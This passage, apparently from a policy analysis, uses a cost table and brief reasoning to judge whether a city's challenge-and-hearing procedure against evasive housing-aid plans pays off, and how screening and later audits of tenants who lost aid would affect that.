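| 1 in 20, harmless plans worth $10 million each | $30 million | $33.9 million |
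| 1 in 100 | $30 million | $36.8 million |
| 1 in 100, with quick screening | $30 million | $19 million |

The result depends heavily on how common evasive plans are. If only one in 100 is harmful, the city would do better without the procedure, because harassing the 99 harmless proposers would do more harm than the tenants gain. The city would also do better without it if the harmless plans were so valuable that wrongful rulings against them destroyed more than the procedure saved.

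Quick screening can reverse the result for rare harms. In the last row, the adjudicator first sorts challenges by how many tenants would lose their aid. I assume that this screening still sends one harmless plan in ten to a hearing and wrongly dismisses the challenge to the harmful plan a quarter of the time. Even so, the total falls by nearly half.

The 40% figure matters most, but the city can't know it in advance. If the developer could buy a controlling share of the votes, the figure would be close to 100%, and the procedure would only add costs. A year after adopting each plan, the city could estimate the figure by counting the eligible tenants who had stopped receiving aid. If the count kept exceeding 200 for plans that had survived a challenge, proposers would evidently have learned to fool the adjudicator. The count would be reliable only if the city kept the developer's renewal office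 from deciding who was still eligible.
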